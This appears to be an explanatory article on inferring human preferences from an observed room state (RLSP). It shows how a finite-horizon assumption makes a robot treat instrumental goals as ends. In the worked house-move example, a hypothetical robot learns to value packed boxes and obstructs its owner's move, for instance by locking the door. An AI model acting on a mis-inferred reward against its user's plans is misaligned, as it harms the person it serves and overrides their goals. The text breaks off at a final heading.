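# Finite-horizon and infinite-horizon models of a human when an AI infers preferences from an observed state

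## How can the state of a room reveal what its owner wants?

Inferring preferences from an observed state means working out what a person wants from the condition of a place where they have been acting. It is part of reward learning, a field of artificial intelligence (AI) research in which machines estimate people's goals from evidence because nobody can write those goals down in full. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), where they call the person Alice.

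In the main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door on the far side of a room but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen her in this room. At deployment, when it starts to act, it finds the vase unbroken, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point, since the shortest route runs straight through it. The remaining explanation is that she took care to avoid it, so the robot should go round it too. The room also has carpets, but walking on them leaves no mark in this example, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether Alice minds that.

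When people give instructions, they tend to leave out preferences that are already satisfied, because they don't think of them. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves. It may track dirt over the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, or split dishes into smaller ones to serve more of them. One could penalise the robot for every change it makes to its surroundings, but that would also discourage changes its owner wants. A robot sent for coffee might go out and buy a cup to avoid disturbing the coffee maker.

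Signs of effort can also indicate what a person wants done. Someone has to put apples in a basket, so a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone took the trouble to arrange.

People readily infer what someone wanted from the traces they left in a room. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 adults 23 small maps of a room. Each map had three possible goals, up to three doors and a pile of cookie crumbs dropped by an unseen visitor. The participants rated how likely the visitor was to be heading for each goal and, if there were several doors, to have entered through each one. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the predictions of a computer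 model that, much like RLSP, reconstructs the paths the visitor could have taken and adds up their probabilities.

Research on household robots now uses the state of a home as evidence more loosely. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching robots about a user's belongings, describes methods that learn how people organise their things from past arrangements and the current scene. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) tries to explain such arrangements using four considerations, including habit and practicality. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the arrangement a robot finds is entirely reliable. RLSP is older and works only in toy worlds, but it spells out its model of the person, so one can see which assumption produces which conclusion.

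### Alice's house as a decision problem

The model represents Alice's life in the house as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of someone making a series of choices. A state is a full description of the house at one moment, including where Alice is standing, whether the vase is whole, and how many apples are in the basket. An action is something she can do in one time step, such as stepping left, picking up an apple, or doing nothing.

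The dynamics give the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, stepping onto the vase breaks it, and no action mends it. The dynamics also cover changes that Alice doesn't cause, such as dust settling on a shelf. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the house got into that state.

A reward function scores each state by how much Alice wants it for its own sake. RLSP assumes that this score is a weighted sum:

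r(s) = θ·f(s)

Here f(s) is a list of features, or measurable facts about the state, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Suppose the features are the number of broken vases, the number of apples in the basket and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and her weights are −5, 2 and 0. A house with one broken vase and two apples in the basket then scores −5 + 4 = −1, whether or not Alice is on the carpet. The robot knows f, and its task is to estimate θ.

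It also needs a rule that connects what Alice wants with what she does. People misplace things and take odd routes, so a rule by which she always picks the best action would fail the first time she made a mistake. RLSP models her as Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with how good it is, but no action is impossible. If putting a mug on the near shelf is one unit better for Alice than putting it on the far shelf, she chooses the near shelf about 73% of the time. If it is five units better, she does so more than 99% of the time. Jeon and colleagues derive this rule for a person who settles for a choice that is good enough on average, and note that psychologists and economists use it widely.

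The rule still assumes that Alice more or less knows how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a big limitation when the person is still learning to act well in the environment. Someone who moved in last week may keep the pans in an inconvenient place because she has not yet found a better one.

### From watching Alice to seeing only her room

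If the robot could watch Alice at work, it could use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The evidence is a set of trajectories, each a full record of states and actions, such as Alice standing by the sofa, stepping left and then standing by the window. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

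RLSP builds on a version of the method with the name maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For any candidate θ, it first works out how good each action would be for an Alice with those weights. Going backwards in time, it computes

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The first term is the reward of the state Alice is in. The second is its continuation value, the reward she expects to collect afterwards if she takes action a now and goes on acting. The value Vₜ(s) of being in a state is a softened maximum over the actions open to her there, ln Σ exp Qₜ(s, a), and she takes action a with probability

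πₜ(a | s, θ) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)).

These probabilities and the dynamics determine how likely any complete trajectory is under θ. The algorithm then looks for the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, because the model allows for mistakes, a demonstration that is not perfectly optimal for any interesting reward still has some probability, so the method can learn from it.

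The robot in Alice's living room has no such record. It sees one state, the observed state s0, and everything that led up to it is hidden. Shah and colleagues therefore keep the model of Alice and change what counts as the evidence. They ask how likely it is that an Alice with weights θ, after acting for T steps, would have left the room exactly as the robot finds it. Many different pasts could have ended there, so they add up the probabilities of all of them:

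p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(start) × Π πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, θ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that begins T steps before deployment and ends in s0, where T is the lookback window. The product runs over the T steps of one such sequence, and p(start) is the probability of its first state. If there are two apples in the basket, Alice may have picked both this morning, or one yesterday and one today. Each of these possible pasts adds its probability to the sum.

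The vase is a simpler case because it can't be mended, so finding it intact rules out every past in which Alice walked into it. Some invented numbers show how quickly this evidence accumulates. Suppose Alice loses one unit of reward in extra steps when she goes round the vase, and she chooses her route independently each time she crosses the room. If she is indifferent to the vase, she goes round it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If she would lose five units by breaking it, she goes round with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. After one crossing, an intact vase is less than four times as likely if Alice is careful as if she is indifferent. After ten crossings, the probability that the vase is intact is about two in a million if she is indifferent and 83% if she is careful, a ratio of more than 400,000 to one.

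RLSP picks the θ that makes p(s0 | θ) as large as possible while taking into account a prior, which describes which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the room. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over the weights, in their experiments. They also tried estimating the full range of plausible weights instead of the single best ones, but this was slower and noisier.

Listing every possible past is impractical even in a small house, since five available actions at each of ten steps give nearly ten million sequences. The algorithm instead uses dynamic programming, which works through time one step at a time and keeps a running total for each state. It then improves θ little by little. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method to larger problems, describes this improvement as a comparison of two simulations.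 Suppose the algorithm starts with the guess that Alice wants the vase broken. It simulates backwards from the observed room, where the vase is intact, and every past contains an intact vase. It then simulates forwards from the beginning of those pasts with an Alice who fits the guess, and she breaks the vase. Because the simulations differ, the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases and raises the weight on intact ones. It stops when the two simulations agree.

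### What the robot must already know

A robot can infer this much from a single snapshot only because it already knows a good deal, including the room's dynamics. Shah and colleagues note that without the dynamics, it is hard to tell whether Alice caused a feature of the room or it came about by itself. Vases gather dust under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase is weak evidence of what she wants. A robot that did not know that dust settles would have to attribute the dust to something Alice did, and it might conclude that she likes her vases dusty. People also take natural causes into account. In a review of how humans read physical traces, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people usually take order as a sign that someone has been there, but that this tendency disappears or even reverses when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order.

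A good model of the dynamics also shows where the state gives no evidence of a preference. Everyone wants oxygen in the air, but no human put it there, so RLSP would not infer that preference from the atmosphere. The robot also needs some idea of the initial state. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Alice walks out of San Francisco airport, and which flight she took depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo.

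The features matter just as much. Suppose the robot dropped the formula r(s) = θ·f(s) and allowed any assignment of scores to states. The observed state would then have a trivial explanation, which is that Alice wants exactly this arrangement and values nothing else, so r(s) = 1 if s = s0, and 0 otherwise. If that preference were strong enough, it would produce s0 more reliably than ordinary wishes would, so a method that looks for the best fit tends to select it. The result is useless as a guide to action, because it counts moving a cup as just as bad as smashing the vase. Lindner and colleagues expect this sort of outcome if one trains a neural network to output the reward directly, so they learn the features separately and keep the reward linear in them. Full demonstrations do not remove the difficulty. Rawat and Rust show that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability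 reproduces any observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants.

A short list of features blocks the degenerate answer because each feature's weight applies in many states. If broken vases are bad in this room, they are bad in every other arrangement of it. But the result depends heavily on which features are chosen, and in the original experiments the researchers wrote the list by hand.

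Even with sensible features, the inferred reward favours leaving things as they are, because the method assumes that Alice has already arranged the room to her liking. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in a later dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. In the 2019 experiments, the robot therefore maximised a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward its instructions specified. The assumption behind the bias is false in some homes. Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the mess how tidy he wants the room to be.

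### Means, ends and tomorrow

Bob's room shows something he has not got round to, but a room can also show something half finished. Suppose the robot starts work the day before Alice moves house, when the living room is full of packed boxes. Someone packed them, so by the reasoning about apples and shoes, Alice must have wanted them there. She did, but only as an instrumental goal, something she seeks because it leads to something else she wants. Her final preference, the thing she wants for its own sake, is to be settled in the new home with her belongings unbroken.

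In the model, a living room full of boxes has little or no reward, and Alice may even dislike it. But the day before the move, it has a high continuation value because it helps the next day go well. Qₜ adds the two, and Alice's choice depends only on the total, so her effort in packing is evidence about that total. To learn what she wants for its own sake, the robot has to judge how much of the total lies in the future, which depends on how far ahead it assumes she is planning.

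That distance is her planning horizon, which can be finite or infinite. In a finite-horizon model, Alice adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores anything later. In an infinite-horizon model, she plans with no fixed end, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Rawat and Rust describe the infinite-horizon version as the dominant paradigm both in reinforcement learning and in the branch of economics that estimates people's preferences from their choices. RLSP uses a finite horizon and assigns zero value to anything after Alice reaches the observed state.

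In the cookie-crumb model of Lopez-Brau and colleagues, crumbs can fall anywhere along the visitor's path, so a trace from the middle of a journey can be evidence of where the visitor was heading. RLSP instead treats the room at deployment as the end of the journey. What happens to the inference if the model assumes that Alice stops planning at time 0, but the real Alice has a van coming in the morning?

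## Where does the calculation assume that Alice stops?

RLSP works out Alice's choices backwards in time, and a backward calculation needs a value to start from. The formula for Qₜ uses Vₜ₊₁, the value of being in a state one step later. At the last step there is no later step to consult, so someone has to decide what to put there. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Shah and colleagues put zero for every state. They number Alice's steps from 0 to T in that appendix and write the condition as V with the subscript T + 1. If we shift the clock so that the robot arrives at time 0, it becomes

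V₁(s) = 0 for every state s.

The calculation assumes that Alice stops at deployment. She may have years of plans for the house, but in the calculation nothing that happens after that has any value to her.

### Working back from deployment

At time 0 the continuation value is gone and only the reward of the current state is left:

Q₀(s, a) = θ·f(s)

The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so all actions are equally good. Alice formally takes one more action in the model as the robot arrives, but she picks it at random and it doesn't affect the inference. The value of the state is V₀(s) = θ·f(s) + ln n, where n is the number of actions available to her. The ln n term comes from the softened maximum and never affects a choice if n is the same in every state.

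One step earlier, Alice makes the last choice that can change what the robot finds:

Q₋₁(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) θ·f(s′) + ln n

The first term is the reward of the state Alice is already in, and the last is a constant, so neither affects her choice of action. Only the middle term, the expected reward of the state at time 0, depends on what she does. At her last choice before deployment, she therefore weighs only the state that the robot will see. Ten steps before deployment, she weighs the next ten states. The last state she weighs is the observed one, however many steps remain.

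This makes Alice's behaviour change as deployment approaches, even though her preferences stay the same. Suppose she is harvesting apples. Picking an apple takes one step, putting it in the basket takes another, and at each step she either continues the job or waits. The only feature is the number of apples in the basket, with a weight of 2, so an apple in her hand is worth nothing in itself. If she is standing by the tree with empty hands three steps before deployment, the probability that she picks an apple is 92% under the equations. It falls to 81% two steps before deployment and to 50% one step before, when the apple can no longer reach the basket in time and picking it is worth no more than waiting.

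This kind of countdown is normal in finite-horizon models. Gleave and Toyer explain that the best action in such a model can depend on the time as well as the state, whereas with an infinite horizon, infinitely many steps always remain, so a state has the same value whenever Alice reaches it. If Alice had no fixed stopping point, she would pick the apple with the same probability at every step.

The questionable part of setting V₁ to zero is that it gives every state the same value. The number itself does not affect the probabilities of Alice's actions. If Alice expected 100 units of reward after deployment whatever state she left the house in, V₁ would be 100 everywhere, every earlier Q and V would rise by 100, and the probabilities exp(Q − V) would not change. Using the same V₁ for all states assumes that no state of the house at deployment leaves Alice better placed for the future than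 any other. For example, it assumes that she is no better off starting the next minute with an apple in her hand than with an empty hand.

In other settings, a reward of zero after the end can cause problems. Many simulated tasks end when something happens, such as a robot falling over. Gleave and Toyer suggest treating a recording of such a task as if it continued forever in a dummy state, whose reward the algorithm should learn along with the rest. They write that implementations often fix that reward at zero unintentionally. If the learned reward is positive at every step before the fall, staying upright always increases the total, so the algorithm can seem to do well whatever it has learned about the task. RLSP avoids this problem because its Alice reaches the end at the same time whatever she does.

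### The same ending in the gradient

To find the best weights, RLSP needs to know how a small change in θ would change the probability of the observed state. This is the gradient, and the boundary condition turns up there in a second form. Shah and colleagues show that when the weights change, the value of a state changes in proportion to the features Alice expects to meet from there on. They write these expected features as Fₜ(s) and compute them backwards, just like the values:

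Fₜ(s) = f(s) + Σ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) Fₜ₊₁(s′), starting from F₀(s) = f(s)

The sum runs over actions and next states. The starting condition follows from V₁ = 0. Since the value after deployment is zero under any weights, changing the weights doesn't change it, so the time after deployment contributes no features. At time 0, Alice's expected future features are therefore just f(s0), the features of the room as the robot finds it.

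Each step of a possible past then adds the following amount to the gradient:

g(s, a) = f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Fₜ₊₁(s′) − Fₜ(s)

This is the difference between the features expected after Alice's action and those expected on average from the same state. If her action leads to more of some feature than average, the algorithm raises that feature's weight. It adds up these differences from time −T to time −1, then averages over all the pasts that could have produced s0, counting likelier pasts more.

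In the apple example, suppose the algorithm starts with a weight of 0 on apples in the basket, so that its simulated Alice acts at random. If she drops an apple into the basket at the last step, the basket gains one apple, compared with an average gain of half an apple when she acts at random. The step therefore adds ½ to the gradient for that weight, as it should. If she instead picks an apple from the tree at the last step, the basket holds the same number at time 0 as if she had waited, so the step adds nothing and gives the robot no evidence that she wants apples in the basket. But if carrying an apple is also a feature, that feature receives the ½, just as an owner's packing right before a move can be taken as evidence that the owner wants boxes.

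Lindner and colleagues' comparison of two simulations has the same limit, because the algorithm adds up features in both only up to deployment.

### One symbol for two lengths of time

Shah and colleagues define T as the "finite planning horizon", but in the next part of their paper it is also the lookback window. When they discuss what happens if the robot assumes the wrong T, much of their reasoning is about how long Alice has been at work, for instance that two apples would be a poor harvest for 100 steps. A larger T may therefore not solve the problem, because it would lengthen the time she is assumed to have been at work as well as her planning horizon.

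How long a person has been acting in an environment and how far ahead they plan are separate facts. Someone who moved in last week may intend to stay for twenty years, so a model of them would need a short lookback window and a long planning horizon. A tenant of thirty years may plan only a few hours ahead, which would require a long window and a short horizon.

RLSP uses one number, T, for both the length of the window and Alice's planning horizon. At the first step in the window Alice looks T steps ahead, at the next step T − 1, and so on down to one, so T is her planning horizon only at the first choice. Whatever the value of T, the window ends at deployment. If the robot raises T from 10 to 100, the window starts 90 steps earlier, but the same equations govern the last ten steps. Five steps before deployment, an Alice in a given state chooses each action with the same probability whether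 T is 10, 100 or a million.

A longer window does help with plans that begin and end inside it. If Alice picks an apple forty steps before deployment, she has plenty of time to put it in the basket, so the model can explain the picking by her wish for a full basket. The problem only affects plans still under way when the robot arrives.

Lindner and colleagues also introduce T as a planning horizon, but they use it as a lookback window. They write that T "encoded the separation in time" between the initial and observed states in the original algorithm, where a wrong value could lead to bad results. Their version doesn't use the robot's knowledge of the initial state, so they consider T "no longer critical" and can vary it during training. They start at T = 1, where it is easiest to make the two simulations agree, and increase it one step at a time to 10. Results got worse when they went up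 to T = 30, probably because errors in their learned model of the past built up. These are good reasons for choosing how far back to simulate, but they are unrelated to how far ahead a person plans.

Their version also loosens the link between the two quantities. It trains the simulated Alice with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gives her a single policy for all time steps, so her choices no longer depend on how long remains until the robot arrives. But the feature totals still end at time 0, so the calculation does not count anything she would do afterwards.

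### Where the assumption came from

Shah and colleagues took the zero from the method they were adapting. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) sets out the same kind of backward calculation, which uses only the immediate features at the last step.

This assumption fits some of the data that Ziebart and colleagues use well. One of their experiments simulates a mechanic working on a car that won't start. At each step the mechanic tests or repairs a component, and each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration. The aim is to infer from the record of these actions how much weight the mechanic gives to each factor. Each simulated job ends when the car works again. The mechanic has then finished, so a continuation value of zero is appropriate.

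Their other two experiments have less natural endings. In one, a simulated helicopter tries to hover for 100 steps, though it could go on hovering after that. In the other, three players chase and avoid one another on a four-by-four grid for 40 steps. Catching someone does not end the game, so the recording stops mid-game. Ziebart and colleagues, who devised the method, also drew the players' planning horizons at random from a range, separately from the length of the recording. They therefore did not need to assume, when generating their data, that a player's plans end when the recording does.

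A wrong assumption about the ending also does less harm when there is a full demonstration. The helicopter record contains 100 actions, and the consequences of an action at step 20 have another 80 steps to appear. The boundary condition mainly distorts the model of the last few choices, and the rest of the record can outweigh them. RLSP, however, uses only the state at the boundary, which may depend heavily on the last few choices.

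Shah acknowledged the mistake soon after the paper came out. In *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), dated 14 February, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Shah was a graduate student, announced two blog posts about the work. Writing about the paper's limitations at that time, Shah called the finite horizon clearly a bad model, since Alice will still be acting in the house after the robot arrives, and said there had been no good reason for it. The team had followed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the assumption is much more reasonable, and did not notice the problem until the project was nearly done. By then the finite-horizon version was working well enough that they decided against the large amount of work needed to redo everything with an infinite horizon.

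The assumption was therefore never a considered view of how people plan. The team had tested the algorithm only in its own small grid worlds, so "well enough" is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform in real homes.

The paper's discussion of limitations comes close to this problem. People often make long-term plans that break a large goal into smaller ones. For example, someone might clear the kitchen counter so that they can lay tiles as part of a renovation. Shah and colleagues warned that a robot that does not observe the whole plan may infer bad rewards, especially if it knows little about the initial state. They did not know whether or how much this would matter in practice, and hoped to investigate it in more realistic environments.

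They attribute the danger to "a choice of T that is too small", and the conference version of April 2019, two months after Shah's admission, keeps that wording. This diagnosis is right when the missing part of the plan is its beginning, but not when the missing part is still to come. If the robot arrives just after the renovation and looks back only an hour, it will miss most of the work, which a larger T would include. But if it arrives while the counter is bare and the tiles are in the garage, looking back a year may include the day Alice ordered them, but the calculation will still end before she lays the first one.

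## How does the assumption turn means into ends?

The example of boxes packed for a house move comes from Shah, who warned that the robot might infer that Alice really wants the boxes in her living space. Shah gave no numbers, so the calculation below uses invented ones. It also reduces Alice's life to a single decision so that readers can follow the whole inference by hand.

### The move in numbers

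One step before deployment, at time −1, Alice either packs or does nothing. If she packs, there are boxes in the living room at time 0, when the robot arrives. The van comes, and she spends the next nine steps in her new home without boxes. If she doesn't pack, the van leaves without her and she stays in the old home. The reward function gives weight θ_b to each step with boxes in the living room and weight θ_n to each step in the new home. A step in the old home without boxes scores zero.

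Before it looks at the room, the robot gives each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it considers Alice equally likely to like or dislike each thing. Then it sees the boxes, which in this tiny world can only mean that she packed.

In the finite-horizon model, the nine steps in the new home come after deployment and count for nothing. Packing is worth θ_b to Alice and doing nothing is worth 0, so the Boltzmann rule gives

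P(pack) = σ(θ_b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The most probable weights are those that maximise

ln σ(θ_b) − θ_b²/2 − θ_n²/2

The first term is higher for weights that make packing likely. The other two come from the prior and penalise large weights. At the maximum, θ_b = 1 − σ(θ_b), which gives θ_b ≈ 0.40. The new home's weight appears only in the penalty, so θ_n = 0. The robot concludes that Alice likes boxes but learns nothing about how she feels about the new home.

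Now suppose the robot assumes that Alice goes on planning after it arrives. Packing gives her one step with boxes and nine in the new home:

P(pack) = σ(θ_b + 9θ_n)

The same procedure gives θ_b ≈ 0.04 and θ_n ≈ 0.35. The weight on the new home is nine times as large because Alice spends nine times as long there. The boxes still get a small positive weight because the robot has seen nothing that rules out her liking them.

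From time 1, the robot can either help load the van or keep the boxes in the living room, for instance by locking the front door. The table gives the total reward the robot expects over those nine steps.

| | Alice stops planning at deployment | Alice goes on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on boxes, θ_b | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the new home, θ_n | 0 | 0.35 |
| Total if the boxes stay for nine steps | 3.6 | 0.4 |
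| Total if Alice moves | 0 | 3.2 |

A robot that maximises the reward from the finite-horizon model obstructs the move, while one that maximises the reward from the continuing model helps with it. If the real Alice dislikes boxes (weight −1) and likes the new home (weight 0.5), the obstruction leaves her with a total reward of −9 over the nine steps instead of a possible 4.5.

This mistake is more active than Shah and colleagues expected from RLSP. They thought a robot that could do nothing would probably do nothing, because the inferred reward favours the status quo. But their reasoning holds only if the room stays the same when left alone. Here Alice and the van are about to change it, so the robot has to intervene to keep it as it is.

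An instruction from Alice might prevent this, since the robot also takes the reward from its instructions into account. If she had asked for help loading the van, the two rewards would conflict, and the result would depend on how much weight the designers gave to instructions. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the robot to tell Alice about such a conflict and ask her for more information, and here a single question would probably be enough.

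The choice of nine steps makes little difference to the contrast. With a discount factor of 0.9, the nine steps in the new home count as about five and a half, and the weights become 0.08 for boxes and 0.43 for the home. But if Alice's plans reach only one step past deployment, boxes and the home each get a weight of 0.34.

Extending Alice's planning horizon only helps if the robot can also predict what the boxes lead to, which here requires knowing about the van. Suppose the robot assumes that Alice keeps planning, but also believes that the boxes will stay in the living room for the next nine steps. Packing then gives her ten steps with boxes, and the most probable θ_b is 0.34, hardly better than the finite-horizon answer.

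### How the future ends up in the reward

The finite-horizon model has no place for the new home, so it has to explain Alice's effort by something that is in the room at time 0. The same thing happens in general. Suppose that Alice is in state s and has one choice left before deployment. Write r(s0) for the reward of the state she leaves and W(s0) for its continuation value. The real Alice, who goes on planning, chooses action a with a probability proportional to

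exp( Σ P(s0 | s, a) [r(s0) + W(s0)] )

where the sum runs over the states that could result. In the finite-horizon model, W is missing, and the robot has to choose a reward r̂ so that the probabilities proportional to

exp( Σ P(s0 | s, a) r̂(s0) )

match what Alice does. They match exactly if

r̂(s0) = r(s0) + W(s0) + c

where c is any constant, which again has no effect on her choices. The data also push the robot towards this answer. If each action has a certain outcome, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions equals the difference in r̂ between the two resulting states. Enough observations fix that ratio, and therefore fix r̂, up to a constant, for all the states Alice was choosing between. This is the conflation of reward and value: the robot counts everything Alice expects from the future as something she enjoys now.

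In the moving example, an Alice with weights of −1 and 0.5 has r = −1 and W = 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 for a room full of boxes, so r + W = 3.5. She packs with probability σ(3.5), or about 97%. If the robot could inspect the homes of thousands of people exactly like her on the day before a move, it would find boxes in about 97% of them and settle on a box weight of 3.5. A single home gives only 0.40 because the prior keeps the estimate close to zero. The true weight is −1, so in this case more data makes the estimate worse.

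Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a closely related result for a different kind of evidence, a person's comparisons of two short sequences of events. In the simplest case, both sequences start in the same state and last one step. The person judges each by the reward along the way plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learning algorithm assumes the person judges by reward alone. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the reward it learns equals value up to a constant. Their definition of value includes the reward of the state, so it corresponds to r + W here. They also show that optimising even a slight mixture of reward and value can lead to very bad behaviour in some environments.

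A robot needs the right explanation of Alice's choices, even if a wrong one predicts them just as well, because the robot can often do things that Alice did not consider or could not do. The best action can then depend on which explanation is right. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and eats vegetables for her health.

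Economists face a version of this problem when they estimate preferences from purchases. A static demand model assumes that shoppers compare only what the products offer now, while a dynamic one also includes the value of being able to choose again later. Fukasawa (2022), in *The biases in applying static demand models under dynamic demand*, rewrites the dynamic model so that it looks like a static one. The continuation value becomes part of an extra term in the utility of each product, along with the effects of what shoppers already own. A researcher who uses a static model omits this term, and because it tends to vary with prices and product features, the omission distorts the estimated preferences for them. The distortion disappears if the extra term is the same for all products at all times, just as a continuation value that is equal in every state would not distort the preferences inferred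 in RLSP.

The direction of the error is hard to guess. Fukasawa compares studies of how strongly demand responds to price, measured by the percentage drop in sales when the price rises by 1%. In one study of the car market, the static model gave 4.79 and the dynamic model 4.19. In another, they gave 2.39 and 8.81. Leaving out the future is only part of the reason, because a static model also leaves out who already owns a car, and Fukasawa shows that this second omission alone makes demand look too responsive.

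In RLSP, the reward can account for the future only through the features on the robot's list. Suppose the list has a feature for books on the shelves but none for boxes. Packing empties the shelves, so the moving example now gives shelved books a weight of −0.40, and the robot concludes that Alice dislikes them. If both features are on the list, the robot concludes a little more weakly that Alice likes boxes (0.34) and dislikes shelved books (−0.34). It might then keep the boxes and take the books off the shelves in the new home.

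### More than one chance to pack

Alice usually acts for many steps before the robot arrives, and in that case r̂ can't match r + W as closely. The continuation value W counts once, at the end of the lookback window, but the finite-horizon model counts r̂ at every step, including earlier steps when the boxes were already there.

Suppose Alice can pack two steps before deployment, one step before, or not at all, and the boxes stay packed until the van comes. Her true weights of −1 and 0.5 mean that she wants to move but doesn't want to live among boxes for longer than she has to. Packing early is worth −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, packing late is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and not packing is worth 0. When every action has a certain outcome, the Boltzmann model gives each complete plan a probability proportional to e raised to its total reward. Alice therefore packs late 72% of the time, early 26%, and not at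 all 2%.

No box weight in the finite-horizon model reproduces this behaviour. If the weight is positive, Alice's most likely plan is to pack early, because that gives her more time with the boxes, and if it is negative, her most likely plan is not to pack at all. A robot that had watched her put off packing and then do it would have evidence that its model was wrong.

RLSP uses only the observed state, and the boxes look the same at time 0 no matter when Alice packed them. People like her have boxes about 98% of the time, and the finite-horizon model now needs a weight of 1.83 to match that rate. This is roughly half of the earlier 3.5, because the simulated Alice can collect the reward for the boxes twice. With ten steps in which to pack, the weight drops to 0.25. With a hundred steps it is −0.01, because with that many chances even an Alice who is indifferent to boxes would probably have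 packed them.

A longer window therefore reduces the error in this example, but θ_n stays at zero because the new home still lies outside the window. The robot no longer has a reason to block the van, but it still has no reason to help load it. Marklund and colleagues report a similar effect for comparisons of longer sequences, where the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

### Packed bags, full pantries and flour on the counter

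The moving boxes are one of several kinds of misreading. The grouping below, which is not from any of the papers, sorts the cases by how the thing the robot finds is connected to Alice's future, because that connection affects what the robot gets wrong.

Boxes, a packed suitcase in the hall, and scaffolding around a house are all preparations, so their continuation value is temporary. The suitcase helps Alice until she leaves for the airport, and the scaffolding helps until the roofers finish. After that, both are in the way. But RLSP's weights don't change over time, so a robot that arrives while the scaffolding is up may learn a lasting preference for it and count it as a loss when the roofers take it down.

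Preparations can also last much longer than the event they are for, which makes them hard to tell from habits. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about inverse reinforcement learning in general, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A system that understands the goal could be right every day, but small errors in its understanding might bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong explanation would then predict better. They add that the data may leave out the goal. Someone's online activity may show that they read course notes most days, but not that they passed the exam or got an internship as a result. For RLSP, the goal is always missing from the data if it comes after deployment.

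A stock is something Alice keeps to use up later, such as savings or a full pantry. If she has ten tins of tomatoes and the model assumes she has no future in which to eat them, it implies that she values having them on the shelf. A robot that acts on this inference may be reluctant to open one for dinner. It may also buy far too many, because the reward is a weighted sum and the weight on tins stays the same however many she has. Suppose Alice uses one tin a week and they go off after ten weeks. An eleventh tin is no use to her, but the robot gives it, and even a hundredth, the same score as the first.

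The robot can make the opposite mistake about a stock that Alice has begun to use. One of Shah and colleagues' test worlds contains a battery-powered toy train. Alice starts with two spare batteries, and by the time the robot arrives she has put one in the train. RLSP infers both that she wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries, since either preference would explain what she did almost equally well. The remaining battery would be valuable to someone who expects to run the train again next week. The finite-horizon model leaves next week out, so this value can't count against the idea that she wants to get rid of batteries.

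Another case is work in progress, such as flour, eggs and butter on a kitchen counter. Alice would not want them left there overnight, and she may like this state less than either the clean counter she had before or the cake she will have in an hour. A packed suitcase can stand in the hall for days without much trouble, but an interrupted job often gets worse with time, as when the butter melts. If the robot learns that the ingredients belong on the counter and acts to keep them there, it stops Alice from making the cake and leaves the kitchen messy.

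Methods other than RLSP can also misread a scene in this way. Some of the household-robot methods in *EgoAsk* learn from the current scene, and others use learned placement preferences to tidy up or set a table. The formula r + W does not apply to them, because they don't model Alice's choices in the same way. But if they learn from a kitchen in the middle of baking, they too could conclude that flour belongs on the counter. The paper also describes research that uses the history of objects and what people do with them to predict which ones they will use next. Such a prediction might help a robot recognise that someone is baking.

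### A room to clean tomorrow

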